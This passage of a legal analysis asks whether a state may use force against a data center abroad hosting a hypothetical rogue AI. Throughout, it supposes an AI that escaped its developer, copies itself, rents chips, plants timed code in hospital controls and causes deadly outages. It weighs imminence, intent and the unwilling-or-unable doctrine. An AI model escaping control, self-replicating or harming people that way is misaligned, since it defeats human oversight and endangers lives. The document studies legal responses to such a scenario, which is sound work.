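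Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, applied the imminence requirement to the way attackers build and launch cyber weapons. He concluded that the more likely a planned operation is to qualify as an armed attack, the more likely the victim is to detect it beforehand. That is less reassuring with an AI, which might complete in hours the preparations that take a human team months.

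### The Bethlehem principles

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, went further in 2012. He published 16 principles on self-defense against non-state actors, one of which lists the circumstances that a state should weigh in deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
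- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- whether the state is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others

The state does not have to know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion. The United Kingdom and Australia publicly endorsed these factors in 2017.

Supporters of Bethlehem's test for imminence argue that a hidden group may give no sign of when or where it will attack, so a state that waited for one would often wait too long. Critics mainly object that the test makes timing only one factor among several, so a state could call a grave but distant threat imminent. They also object that Bethlehem drew on discussions with legal advisers from a limited number of governments, which do not establish the general practice that a customary rule requires. Outsiders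 can also do little to check a claim that rests on secret intelligence about an attack's probability and scale.

The law on using force against an imminent attack remains unsettled. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) argues that without a common definition of imminence, it is practically impossible to assess whether such force is legal. France accepts action against an attack that is certain and about to begin, but rejects preventive force. Brazil and Germany have expressed similar caution.

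### An AI that has harmed no one

V cannot satisfy Webster's formula if the AI is simply running in H, C and D, because nothing forces V to act at once and V has time to ask H to disconnect the AI.

Under the last-chance test, V would have to show both that it was about to lose its chance to stop the AI and that the AI was clearly committed to an armed attack. V could argue that its opportunity shrinks every day, because a self-copying AI may be easiest to stop before it spreads. But the fact that the AI is copying itself and renting chips does not show that it is committed to an armed attack.

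V has a stronger argument under the Bethlehem principles, because they include the scale of the possible harm. V might say that even a small chance of catastrophe is enough, but the same argument would permit a strike on almost any data center running a sufficiently capable AI, including one that its developer fully controlled. The other factors also count against V. The AI has no record of armed activity, and the operator in H could disconnect it within 6 hours without hurting anyone.

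The best-known precedent for attacking a capability is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons that threatened Israel's existence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Unlike a reactor, an AI could begin an attack without any further human decision, so V would have less warning than Israel had. That is a good reason to watch the AI closely and press H early, but it is not evidence that an attack is coming.

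Scholars who have considered AI capabilities directly reach much the same result. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen found it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. A rogue AI could be more dangerous than the government-controlled AI they considered, but the distinction between having a capability and using it is the same.

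Grimal and Pollard (2023), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would relax that distinction. They propose that a state's AI should be able to authorize force against a threat that is not yet imminent if the AI calculates that acting sooner would do less harm. They acknowledge that the law does not generally permit this today. Under their proposal, V would also have to trust its AI's prediction about the rogue AI.

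An AI that has harmed no one could still meet the standard if V had evidence of a particular attack. Suppose investigators found that the AI had placed code in the controls of V's hospitals and set it to run in three hours. Planting the code would probably not be a use of force in itself. Buchan reads state practice as showing that placing software with attack capabilities in another state's systems is not, alone, a use of force. But together with the timer, it would be strong evidence that an attack was about to begin. V could then satisfy the last-chance test, and perhaps even Webster's formula, if there were no quicker or safer way to stop the code.

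### Whether an attack requires intention

In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law*, published in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston argues that even fully autonomous AI leaves the threshold essentially unchanged. In her view, the definition of an armed attack has no subjective element, such as fault or intention, so it does not matter whether a human or an AI started the use of force, or whether either was mistaken. If she is right, H could not rely on the argument that the outage was an accident because no human wanted it. She also argues that the use of AI does not make an attack more or less grave, since gravity depends on scale and effects.

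Buchan reaches a similar conclusion about the ban on force in Article 2(4). Most scholars who have written on the question think that a state breaches the ban only if it intends to use force, and many require an intention to use it against the particular state it hits. Buchan disagrees, partly because of the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The pilots had outdated maps and did not know they were hitting an embassy. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not".

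The example is not conclusive, because China did not expressly invoke Article 2(4), and other scholars treat that omission as evidence for the opposite view. Buchan also relies on recent government statements about cyber operations, none of which makes intent a requirement. But the United States lists the actor's intent among the factors to consider, so intent may affect a borderline case.

The court decisions are less clear on intention than either article suggests. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), *Nicaragua* made the intentions behind an operation irrelevant. Yet the Court said in the same judgment that having little information about the possible motivations for certain incursions made it difficult to decide whether they were armed attacks. In *Oil Platforms*, it took into account that the United States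 had not shown that the missile and mines were aimed specifically at American ships. Most of the Tallinn experts thought intention irrelevant, but a minority would not have counted serious damage that resulted unexpectedly from spying as an armed attack.

The majority view suits AI better. If intention were required, a court would have to decide whether software can intend anything, and would have little reliable evidence of what this AI was trying to do. The deaths in V would be just as serious if the AI had shut down the hospitals to free up electricity for itself. The minority view sensibly aims to prevent wars over accidents, but the requirements of necessity and proportionality can also do this, because a state that learns that the harm was accidental and has ended no longer needs to use force.

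### Whether an attack requires an author

Even if an armed attack does not require intention, it may still require an author. Johnston treats AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of informing a human's decision to do so, and leaves many of the remaining questions to the rules on attribution. Under those rules, a rogue AI's conduct may not be attributable to any state.

Buchan limits his article to AI that states deploy and expressly sets aside whether the ban on force binds non-state actors. He would hold a state responsible for the harm a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen when it deployed the system. He applies this even to an AI that develops the ability to attack on its own, because a state should not deploy a system whose behavior it cannot predict with reasonable confidence. He thought current technology had not reached that stage, but the conduct of OpenAI's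 agents in 2026 came closer to it.

That reasoning is hard to apply to an escaped commercial model, because a court would have no deploying state's foresight to examine. V could instead ask whether anyone would expect shutting down hospitals to cause deaths. That would be a reasonable adaptation of the test, but neither Buchan nor any government has proposed it.

Scale and effects alone cannot define an armed attack. A flood that crosses a border and kills 30 hospital patients is not one. Some further element must distinguish an attack from a disaster, and in every decided case a human being was behind the violence. Even when a computer worm spreads without guidance, a person wrote and released it.

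The AI could plausibly be classified in two ways. The first is as a dangerous object that has escaped, like a toxic cloud from a factory. The outage would then be an emergency, and V would have to rely on H's duty to prevent harm or on a legal ground other than self-defense. This reading keeps Article 51 close to its original subject, violence between organized human communities. It would also make it harder for governments to present software failures as attacks.

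The other approach is to treat the AI as an attacker because of how it behaves. Unlike a flood, an AI that selects targets, breaks through defenses and adapts to resistance presents the victim with much the same problem as an armed group, and force may stop it for much the same reason. On this reading, V should have the same protection it would have had against human hackers who did the same thing, even if no human is behind the AI's conduct.

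The second reading is more persuasive for the deadly outage, where the AI's conduct closely resembles a human attack. It is weaker if the AI merely overloaded the grid while drawing power for its own computers. V would still be asking other states to accept two extensions of the law at once, from states to non-state actors and from human non-state actors to software. There is substantial, though disputed, support in state practice for the first extension but none for the second.

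## Whether the law accepts the unwilling-or-unable doctrine

Even if V can show that the deadly outage was an armed attack and that the AI counts as a non-state actor, V still has to justify bombing H, which has attacked nobody. The usual justification is the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

V's lawyers should keep two disputes separate. The first is whether a non-state actor can commit an armed attack, and support for the view that it can has grown considerably since 2001. The second is whether the victim may then use force in a host state that is not responsible for the attack, and there is much less support for the view that it may.

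### A limit or a license

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former US State Department lawyer, gives the best-known account of the doctrine in *Unwilling or Unable* (2012). She treats it as part of necessity in self-defense, the requirement that force be the only adequate way to stop an attack. When the attacker is an armed group in a country that is not itself an enemy, the victim must ask whether that country is willing and able to deal with the group. If it is, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Otherwise, the victim may use necessary and proportionate force to suppress the threat.

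On this account, the doctrine restrains the victim state. The legal scholar Noam Lubell calls it an additional limitation on self-defense. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, agree that the test belongs within necessity but doubt that it is harmless. Traditionally, a host state that failed to stop an armed group was responsible for that failure and faced countermeasures short of force, whereas under the doctrine the same failure can expose it to military force.

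The disagreement comes from different readings of Article 51. If the article already lets V defend itself against any attacker anywhere, the doctrine narrows V's right. If it covers only attacks for which a state is responsible, the doctrine gives V a right it would otherwise lack.

### The origin in neutrality law

Deeks traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out of it. A warring state may not move troops or munitions across neutral territory, and the neutral state must use due diligence to prevent this. If the neutral state cannot or will not do so, the other side may attack its enemy there. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, wrote in 1758 that if a neutral country let a defeated army recover and prepare a new attack, the other side had grounds to pursue that army across the border. American, British and Canadian military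 manuals contain versions of the rule.

According to Deeks, national laws helped extend the idea from enemy armies to armed groups. Britain and the United States prohibited private military expeditions from their territory against friendly countries, even in peacetime. She also treats the *Caroline* raid as an early case, because Britain complained that the United States had not stopped the rebels. Her article lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force in another state's territory without that state's consent, after attacks entirely or mainly by an armed group or a third state.

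Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, replied in *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, a December 2011 post on the blog Opinio Juris. He pointed out that neutrality law applies to wars between states or recognized belligerents, so for armed groups it is an analogy and not a legal authority. Britain and the United States did not think neutrality law obliged them to pass the peacetime rules, so those rules do not show *opinio juris*. Neutrality law is also older than the UN Charter, which restricts force much more tightly.

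Heller also pointed to a footnote in which Deeks said she had found no cases where states clearly said that they followed the test "out of a sense of legal obligation", though she had also found none where they rejected it. Deeks argued that the test appears often enough in practice to be the right starting point for developing the law, even if it is not yet custom. That is a reasonable argument for developing the rule, but V needs a rule that already permits the strike.

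### Practice before 2014

According to Brunnée and Toope, Israel was the first state to invoke the doctrine under the UN Charter, when it attacked armed groups in Lebanon in the 1970s. The Security Council denounced these operations. In 1996, Turkey told the Council, referring to Iraq and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), that force became inevitable when a neighbor would not or could not stop attacks from its territory. Russia justified its bombing of Chechen fighters in Georgia in similar terms in 2002. The United States publicly criticized that bombing, although it used the doctrine itself.

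Other states often sided with the host. In 2008, Colombia bombed a camp of the FARC, a Colombian rebel army, just inside Ecuador and killed the group's second-in-command. The Organization of American States condemned the raid. Heller cites other condemnations that Deeks ignored, including those of Israel's 1985 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis and of Rwanda's attacks on Hutu rebels in Congo in the late 1990s.

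States that condemn a strike do not necessarily reject the doctrine, since they may think that the attacker used too much force or had too little evidence. But a condemned strike is hard to count as evidence that states accept the doctrine.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice took its *Nicaragua* rule on sending armed bands across a border from the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. That definition also covers a state's "substantial involvement" in an attack by such bands. The Court held, however, that merely supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that the Court read "substantial involvement" so narrowly that the phrase became redundant. Even a broader reading would require the host state, H, to have been involved in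 the AI's attack.

The Court returned to the subject in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had invoked self-defense against attacks from that territory. The Court described Article 51 as applying to an armed attack by one state against another, and noted that Israel did not claim a foreign state was responsible. It also noted that the threat came from territory Israel controlled. Because the Court gave both reasons, lawyers disagree about whether the first would have been enough alone. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal criticized this part of the opinion.

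*Armed Activities* (2005) was closer to V's situation. Uganda had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and claimed self-defense against rebels based there. The Court rejected the claim because it found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the rebels' attacks. It then said it did not need to decide whether the law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces".

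Judges Kooijmans and Simma regretted that the Court had avoided the question. Both thought that a state should not lose its right of self-defense merely because no other state was behind the attack. Kooijmans was thinking of places where government authority had almost disappeared. H would not be such a place unless its government had collapsed.

The separate opinions would help V's argument, but H could cite the judgments themselves. Stahn (2025), in *Save in the Common Interest*, writes that the Court has largely avoided giving guidance on non-state attackers since 2001. He suggests that judges may have wanted decisions that a broad majority could support.

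### The Security Council after September 11

The best evidence that non-state actors can commit armed attacks comes from the Security Council. In September 2001, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the Council adopted Resolutions 1368 and 1373, which both recognized the right of self-defense without mentioning an attack by a state. Kooijmans called this a "new element" and criticized the Court for not considering it in the 2004 opinion.

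The resolutions do not mention a host state that is unwilling or unable to act. The United States and the United Kingdom did not use those words either when they reported their operations in Afghanistan to the Council that October. They emphasized the Taliban government's support for al-Qaeda, which Brunnée and Toope see as reliance on the older idea of substantial involvement. Afghanistan is therefore a weak precedent for striking H, where the AI rented chips from a private operator and got no help from the government.

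### The letters over Syria

Syria was a harder case. From 2014, a US-led coalition bombed the Islamic State, an armed group that was attacking Iraq from Syrian territory. Iraq had consented to strikes on its own soil, but Syria had not. Syria was also fighting the group, so the coalition could not easily treat the Syrian government as an accomplice.

The letters that coalition members sent to the Security Council show which legal grounds they were prepared to put in writing:

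| State | Date of letter | Ground for force in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2014 | Syria was unwilling or unable to prevent attacks from its territory |
| Canada | March 2015 | Similar wording to the American letter |
| Turkey | July 2015 | Used the doctrine's words |
| Australia | September 2015 | Used the doctrine's words, in defense of Iraq |
| France | September 2015 | Article 51, with no detailed reasoning |
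| United Kingdom | November 2014, September 2015 and December 2015 | Self-defense, without the doctrine's words |
| Germany | December 2015 | Syria did not have effective control of the area that the Islamic State occupied |
| Belgium | June 2016 | Similar reasoning to Germany's |

Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, counted 15 states in the coalition bombing Syria, only four of which had explicitly used the doctrine at the UN. The Arab members sent no letters reporting their strikes. Iraq asked for help, but its letters did not mention Article 51.

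Corten doubts that even these four states all acted from legal conviction. In October 2014, Canada's foreign minister told parliament that Canada had no legal basis for strikes in Syria. Canada sent its letter less than six months later. Before Australia adopted the doctrine in 2015, its prime minister had also drawn a legal distinction between bombing Iraq with the Iraqi government's support and bombing Syria.

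Corten is right to give these two letters less weight, because both governments seem to have accepted the doctrine only when they wanted to join the campaign. The letters still count as statements of the governments' positions, since a government can change its mind about the law.

The German and Belgian letters rest on a narrower ground than the American wording does. Corten treats Germany's letter as an implicit use of the doctrine, while Brunnée and Toope see a separate standard for groups that have taken territory from a government. The rogue AI has taken no territory, and H's police could enter the campus at any time. V would therefore have no case on the German wording, though H's refusal at hour 24 might be enough on the American wording.

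The Security Council did not settle whether the law accepts the doctrine. After the Islamic State's attacks in Paris in November 2015, it adopted Resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures" in the territory the group controlled. But the resolution required those measures to comply with international law, and it did not authorize force under Chapter VII or mention Article 51. Stahn observes that both supporters and critics of the doctrine could maintain their positions.

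### Counting supporters and opponents

Elena Chachko and Deeks surveyed governments' positions in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* in October 2016. They wrote that a growing number of states thought force under the doctrine may be lawful. They counted ten states that endorsed the doctrine explicitly, three that endorsed it implicitly, nine that were ambiguous and four that objected.

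Brunnée and Toope reduced the list of supporters to five: the United States, Israel, Australia, Turkey and, less clearly, the United Kingdom. They gave several reasons for removing the others or doubting their support:

- Germany and Belgium had adopted the narrower standard.
- The Czech Republic was unsure whether the doctrine was part of customary law.
- Russia had used the doctrine in Georgia but opposed the coalition's intervention in Syria.
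- Canada had stopped its air strikes after a change of government.

The last reason is weak, and Brunnée and Toope concede that Canada's decision may have been purely political. They kept the United Kingdom on the list because its prime minister had used the doctrine's words twice in public, though the British letters did not contain them.

Heller objected to the way scholars compile such lists. In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015), he warned against counting a state as a supporter merely because it has bombed an armed group, since the state may have relied on another legal theory. In *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015), he criticized a new article for stating the doctrine as law and citing only Deeks, a practice that can make a rule look better established than it is.

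Stahn's more recent list is longer than Brunnée and Toope's and includes Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands. He adds that Austria and Norway accept the doctrine at least where the host state has lost control. He also puts Belgium and Denmark in this more cautious group, which shows how hard it is to classify a government's position from a few sentences in a letter.

The opposition is larger but often less specific. In 2016, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, repeated that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", but did not mention the doctrine by name. In 2018, the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about attempts to justify counterterrorism strikes after the fact as self-defense.

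Mexico rejected the doctrine in a 2021 debate among UN members, arguing that the drafters had deliberately kept Article 51 narrow. Stahn also lists Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Sri Lanka and Venezuela as opponents. China has said that counterterrorism operations abroad should have the consent of the state concerned.

Even on the longer lists, the states that explicitly support the doctrine are a small minority of the UN's 193 members, and most of them are Western. Customary law requires general practice, which the doctrine's defenders can show only by counting states that said nothing as supporters.

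### What silence means

Most governments did not comment on the legality of the strikes in Syria, and supporters of the doctrine can call this silence acceptance. The letters were public, and other states might be expected to object to a claim to bomb a country without its consent. The International Law Commission would treat such silence as possible evidence of acceptance.

But there are other explanations for the silence. Corten notes that Syria took about a year to formally protest against the American-led strikes, and he thinks this may explain why other states stayed quiet. Few governments wanted to appear to be protecting the Islamic State. A government could also have tolerated the strikes because Iraq had asked for help or, after November 2015, because of Resolution 2249.

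The critics have the better argument, because silence cannot show which of several legal grounds a state accepted. Many of the silent states also belonged to a movement that had repeatedly opposed a wider reading of Article 51. Reactions to a strike on H would be just as hard to interpret, because governments might stay silent out of relief that someone had stopped the AI.

### Whether the doctrine is a good rule

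Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, told a seminar of military legal advisers that counting the states that accept the doctrine partly misses the point. If a state may defend itself against a non-state attacker, the law needs some way to balance that state's interests against the host state's. Critics who reject the test have to say what they would use instead.

Critics mainly object that the victim state decides whether the test is satisfied. Brunnée and Toope argue that a rule on force must be clear enough for others to judge whether a state has followed it. Stahn worries that a victim state could call a host unwilling because it preferred arrests to air strikes. Corten points out that the United States never asked the Syrian government for consent, although Deeks's own version of the test puts consent and cooperation first.

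The word "unable" also raises a problem of fairness. A host that does everything in its power and still fails must either consent to foreign intervention or suffer it without consenting. Stahn compares this to nineteenth-century practices that gave states different rights according to their capacities. Deeks considered allowing force only when the host had failed to act with due diligence, but rejected this because a victim would then have to endure attacks as long as a weak government was making an honest effort.

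Both sides have a point if H lacks the means to disconnect the AI, because H's government has done nothing wrong, yet people in V's hospitals will keep dying if nobody stops the AI. The critics' strongest answer is procedural. Stahn would require the victim state to give the host adequate time and seek its consent, and he calls for clearer standards of evidence and compensation for damage to the host state. An offer by V to send engineers would fit this approach, since H has asked for help.

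According to Brunnée and Toope, states have so far applied the doctrine only to countries in the Global South. A rogue AI could change that, because many of the largest data centers are in rich countries, including some that support the doctrine. Ruys warned that the precedents states create can be used against them. An American official who defended V's strike would have to consider whether another government might use the same argument to justify striking a data center in Virginia.

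### Two other ways to justify the strike

*The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg 2022) defends a limited version of the doctrine by comparing it with private law. In English and American law, a person may enter someone else's land in an emergency but must pay for the damage. Blum and Goldberg argue that a victim state's right to enter the host state likewise comes from necessity, not from self-defense.

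Under their approach, a victim would owe compensation to a host that was unable to stop the threat, but a host that was culpably unwilling would lose some or all of its claim. If V leveled the campus in H, it would destroy 38,000 accelerators that were not running the AI. V would have to pay for them if H had lacked the means to act, but perhaps not if H had refused. Denying compensation would be hard on the operator's other customers, who had no part in H's refusal.

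Blum and Goldberg's theory could apply to a rogue AI because necessity depends on the danger, regardless of who or what caused it. They ask whether the doctrine might even justify bombing a foreign chemical plant that threatened irreversible environmental damage across a border. But they assume that some version of the doctrine is plausible under international law, so their analogy cannot prove that states have accepted it.

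Tsagourias considers the doctrine unnecessary. He argues that self-defense is an independent right, not an exception to the ban on force, and that any armed attack triggers it regardless of who carries it out. If the victim incidentally violates the host state's sovereignty while defending itself, the violation is excused under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which provides that lawful self-defense is not wrongful.

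This theory would help V most, because it depends on whether an attack happened and not on who the attacker was. But it has two weaknesses: in *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice treated self-defense as an exception to the ban on force, and the Commission's commentary says that Article 21 leaves open how self-defense affects states other than the attacker, such as H. Tsagourias also sets aside necessity, so even if he is right, V would still have to explain why it could not rely on H to disconnect the AI.

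### Cross-border strikes since 2024

Recent attackers have often used the doctrine's reasoning without naming it. In January 2024, the United States and the United Kingdom began striking the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, after attacks on ships in the Red Sea. They invoked self-defense under Article 51. Stahn sees the doctrine's logic in this justification, since Yemen's government had not consented to the strikes. In Resolution 2722, the Security Council took note of states' right to defend their vessels "in accordance with international law", wording that again left the legal dispute open. Russia objected to such a broad reading of self-defense.

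Iran complained to the Council on January 15 that the strikes violated Yemen's sovereignty. The next day, Iran fired missiles and drones at Jaish al-Adl, a militant group in Pakistan, and said it had aimed only at Iranian terrorists. Pakistan said the attack violated its sovereignty, and the United States condemned it. Two days later, Pakistan struck separatists inside Iran. Its foreign ministry said it had repeatedly warned Iran about their havens in "ungoverned spaces" and that Iran had not acted. Within a week and a half, the two countries had agreed to return their ambassadors.

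Pakistan gave a similar explanation for its strikes in Afghanistan in March 2024, saying it had repeatedly asked the Taliban authorities to act against militants who were attacking Pakistan. The Taliban said the strikes had killed women and children and violated Afghanistan's sovereignty. Pakistan struck again that December, and in October 2025 the two sides fought along the border until Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire.

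Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar on September 9, 2025 drew the widest criticism. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel would act if countries harboring terrorists did not expel them or bring them to justice. He compared the strike to the American pursuit of al-Qaeda after September 11. The Security Council's members, including the United States, condemned the strike in a joint press statement that did not name Israel. Later that month, according to the White House, Netanyahu expressed regret to Qatar for violating its sovereignty.

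These cases show that states outside the West also use the doctrine's reasoning when they are the victims. They are weaker evidence of a legal rule, because Iran and Pakistan each objected when the other used force on its territory. Qatar was also an unusual host because it was mediating between Israel and Hamas, so the criticism may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with Article 51.

### The doctrine's present standing

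Stahn distinguishes four readings of Article 51 that states and scholars now use. They lead to different results if the AI has caused the deadly outage and H refuses to disconnect it:

| Reading of Article 51 | Main requirement | May V strike the campus? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense applies between states | The attack must be attributable to a state | No, because the AI acted for no state |
| Self-defense applies against any attacker | The force must be necessary and proportionate | Possibly |
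| Self-defense applies against state-like groups | The attacker must have features of a state, such as control of territory | No, because the AI controls no territory |
| Self-defense is the wrong response to non-state violence | States should rely on cooperation and other alternatives to force | No |

Only the second reading gives V a realistic argument. It has gained support since 2001, but the International Court of Justice has never adopted it. A court that adopted it would still have to decide whether H must tolerate the strike.

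The unwilling-or-unable doctrine is a serious legal claim that a minority of states make openly, but it has not become a rule of customary international law. Even Tsagourias, who favors a broad right of self-defense, calls its status unsettled and concludes that it is not a reliable basis for action. V's legal adviser could tell ministers that some allies would probably accept the argument, but should warn them that a court might find the strike unlawful.

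V would also be stretching the doctrine from human groups to software, which weakens its position further. The closest official statement may be Austria's 2024 position paper on cyber activities. Tsagourias cites it as an example of a government that includes a host's inability in its definition of a non-state armed attack, but he adds that the paper does not make clear whether the victim may act against the attacker or the host.

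## Judging whether the host state is unwilling or unable

Only a minority of states openly support the unwilling-or-unable doctrine. If it is nonetheless law, V must decide whether H is unwilling or unable to stop the AI. *Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019) explains that the defending state makes this decision first, and that the Security Council and other states may then approve it, reject it or let it pass.

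On their account, a host state has no right to resist lawful self-defense on its territory, so H could not lawfully shoot down V's aircraft if V had correctly judged H unwilling or unable.

### Deeks's factors

States that relied on the doctrine rarely explained how they had applied it. Deeks tried to remedy this in her 2012 article by collecting the reasons these states gave for their operations and listing the factors that recurred. She concedes that this method favors victim states, because they supplied most of the reasons. She thinks a victim state should consider every factor but may decide how much weight to give each.

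The victim state should first seek the host's consent, because it does not need the doctrine if the host agrees to the operation. A 1984 agreement, for instance, let Turkey pursue Kurdish guerrillas inside Iraq. If the host will not let foreign forces act alone, the victim should explore a joint operation. The US Secretary of War took this approach in 1877, when he told the army to invite Mexican cooperation against raids into Texas. Deeks prefers cooperation partly because a second government will have examined the threat, and partly because the two countries' forces are less likely to fight each other by mistake.

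If the host has not consented to the use of force, the victim should first ask it to stop the group and allow a reasonable time for it to do so. Almost every state that has publicly defended such an operation has said that it asked first. During the Second World War, before British sailors boarded the German ship *Altmark* in Norwegian waters to free prisoners, Britain invited Norway to take the ship into Bergen and investigate. How much time is reasonable depends on how soon the next attack is likely. If the host unequivocally refuses, the victim does not have to wait any longer.

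The victim state must also assess the host's control of the area and the capacity of its forces. When the United States sent troops into Cambodia in 1970 to fight North Vietnamese forces, it said it had limited the operation to places where Cambodian authority had disappeared. Russia had a weaker case when it bombed Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002, because American training was improving Georgia's forces. Deeks suggests this may be one reason other states condemned the bombing.

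If the host proposes a plan, the victim should assess it in good faith. Deeks imagines a thousand rebels who attack Macedonia from Bulgaria. Bulgaria offers to send its police, but Macedonia thinks only the army could succeed. Macedonia should accept the plan if a reasonable state would expect it to stop the attacks, even if it might not lead to the capture of every rebel. If in doubt, Macedonia should let Bulgaria try.

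A host that ignored earlier requests will probably ignore the next one, unless its government has changed or its forces have improved. The victim should still ask again. If nobody has launched such an attack from the host's territory before, the victim should be slower to call the host unwilling or unable.

The seriousness of the threat affects all of these judgments. A victim state that expects several more attacks within a week can reasonably demand more of the host than a victim state that suffers an occasional raid.

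### Attacks from servers in a third country

Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, applied the unwilling-or-unable test to computer attacks. In her main hypothetical, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, uses servers in Turkey to compromise an Israeli air force command center, causing two jets to crash. Turkey has no part in the attack. Deeks argues that before disabling the servers, Israel would have to consider whether Turkey was willing and able to stop the attack.

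The factors are the same for cyberattacks, but several are harder to apply. An armed group usually operates from one country or a few, whereas a hacker can use servers in many. A host may ask how the victim traced the attack, and the victim may not want to reveal its methods. The host may be just as reluctant to explain how it will stop the attack. Governments also know much less about each other's cyber capabilities than about their tanks and aircraft, so a victim may struggle to assess a host's capacity unless the two already work closely together.

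One part of the test is easier to apply to servers, because the victim state will know almost at once whether switching one off has worked, while a police operation against rebels may take weeks to prepare. Deeks therefore thinks the victim state has even more reason to let the host state try its own plan first, unless the attack is too serious to allow time for trial and error. She would probably favor the host state's plan to shut off a server even if the victim state could have learned more about the attacker by leaving it on.

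Deeks also suggests that states agree in advance on when one may act in another's networks. The United States already has agreements of this kind for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. A similar agreement between V and H could settle at hour 0 a question that might otherwise take a day.

V should be careful how far it relies on this article. Deeks assumed the victim would respond by computer as a matter of policy, although she did not think the law required it. A host could reasonably tolerate the remote disabling of a server but resist the bombing of a data center, even though both may count as force.

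### What V should send at hour 0

V's notice should do more than complain about the outage. V should ask H to:

- disconnect the AI's 2,000 accelerators and preserve the operator's records
- name an official who has authority over the campus and will answer at any hour
- accept technical help from V, either remotely or on site
- let V disable the accelerators remotely if H cannot get them disconnected
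- report its progress by a stated time

The notice must also give H enough evidence to act on. The AI is using only 5 percent of the campus, so the operator needs to know which accelerators to disconnect. V could send the network addresses used in the attack, the times of the intrusions and any rental accounts it has identified. The operator could compare these with its own records within hours, and V would not have to reveal how it traced the AI.

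H is entitled to check V's claim before acting, because an order to disconnect 2,000 accelerators could harm an innocent customer and the AI may have planted false evidence. If V refuses to share any of its evidence, H's delay is little reason to think H is unwilling to help. Deeks warned in 2012 that a victim state that withholds its evidence will face strong challenges unless it can later show by other means that the attackers were where it said they were.

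### From hour 0 to hour 30

No rule sets a waiting period in hours. The facts of the scenario nevertheless suggest some limits:

| Hour | What happens | What V can conclude about H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | V notifies H | Nothing yet |
| 6 | The operator could have finished by now if it had started at once | Very little, because H may still be checking the evidence |
| 10 | H disconnects the AI | H is willing and able |
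| 24 | H cannot get the AI disconnected and asks for help | H is willing, and V should help before calling it unable |
| 24 | H refuses to act | H is unwilling, unless it is only disputing the evidence |
| 30 | The AI is still running although H has had V's help for 6 hours | H may be unable |

Before hour 6, V can conclude that H is unwilling only if H has already refused, because even a perfectly cooperative host could not have had the AI disconnected by then.

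If V sends its notice when the outage starts and people die at an even rate, about two will die if V waits 6 hours, and seven or eight if it waits 24. V therefore does not have to give H the days or weeks that a host might need to clear an armed group out of the mountains. It can demand a first reply within an hour or two and prepare other options while it waits.

If H disconnects the AI at hour 10, V has no case against H under the doctrine. H took 4 hours longer than the operator needed, which is a reasonable time to read the evidence, find the right officials and give an order. V still has no case against H if the copies in C and D keep attacking V after hour 10, because H has stopped the attack from its own territory.

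The host that asks for help at hour 24 is harder to judge. Its request shows that it is willing, but it has achieved nothing in a day. On Deeks's approach, it would be premature for V to call H unable and strike immediately, because H has proposed a plan that could work. V's engineers could start helping remotely within minutes, and the operator needs only 6 hours. V's argument would be much stronger at hour 30 if the AI were still running, or earlier if the engineers discovered that the plan could not work.

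If H has not replied by hour 6, V should ask again, offer help and set a deadline rather than wait until hour 24. Deeks treats a failure to reply as evidence of unwillingness, but H may be silent because its night staff cannot reach a minister, and V may not be able to tell the difference from abroad.

A refusal at hour 24 ends the waiting only if H is refusing to act rather than disputing V's evidence. If H says that V has identified the wrong accelerators, V should send better evidence or propose that engineers from a neutral country look at the records. If H simply says that it will not interfere with a paying customer, V can treat H as unwilling.

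These times apply only to the deadly outage. The data theft probably gives V no right of self-defense, however H responds. If the AI has not yet attacked, V can give H much longer.

### When V may skip the request

Deeks would let a victim act without first asking the host state if the request would be futile or would damage the victim's ability to defend itself. The United States did not warn Pakistan before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and American officials suggested that a warning might have compromised the mission. She would also let a victim skip the request if it has no time to ask, for example because the group has already launched another attack.

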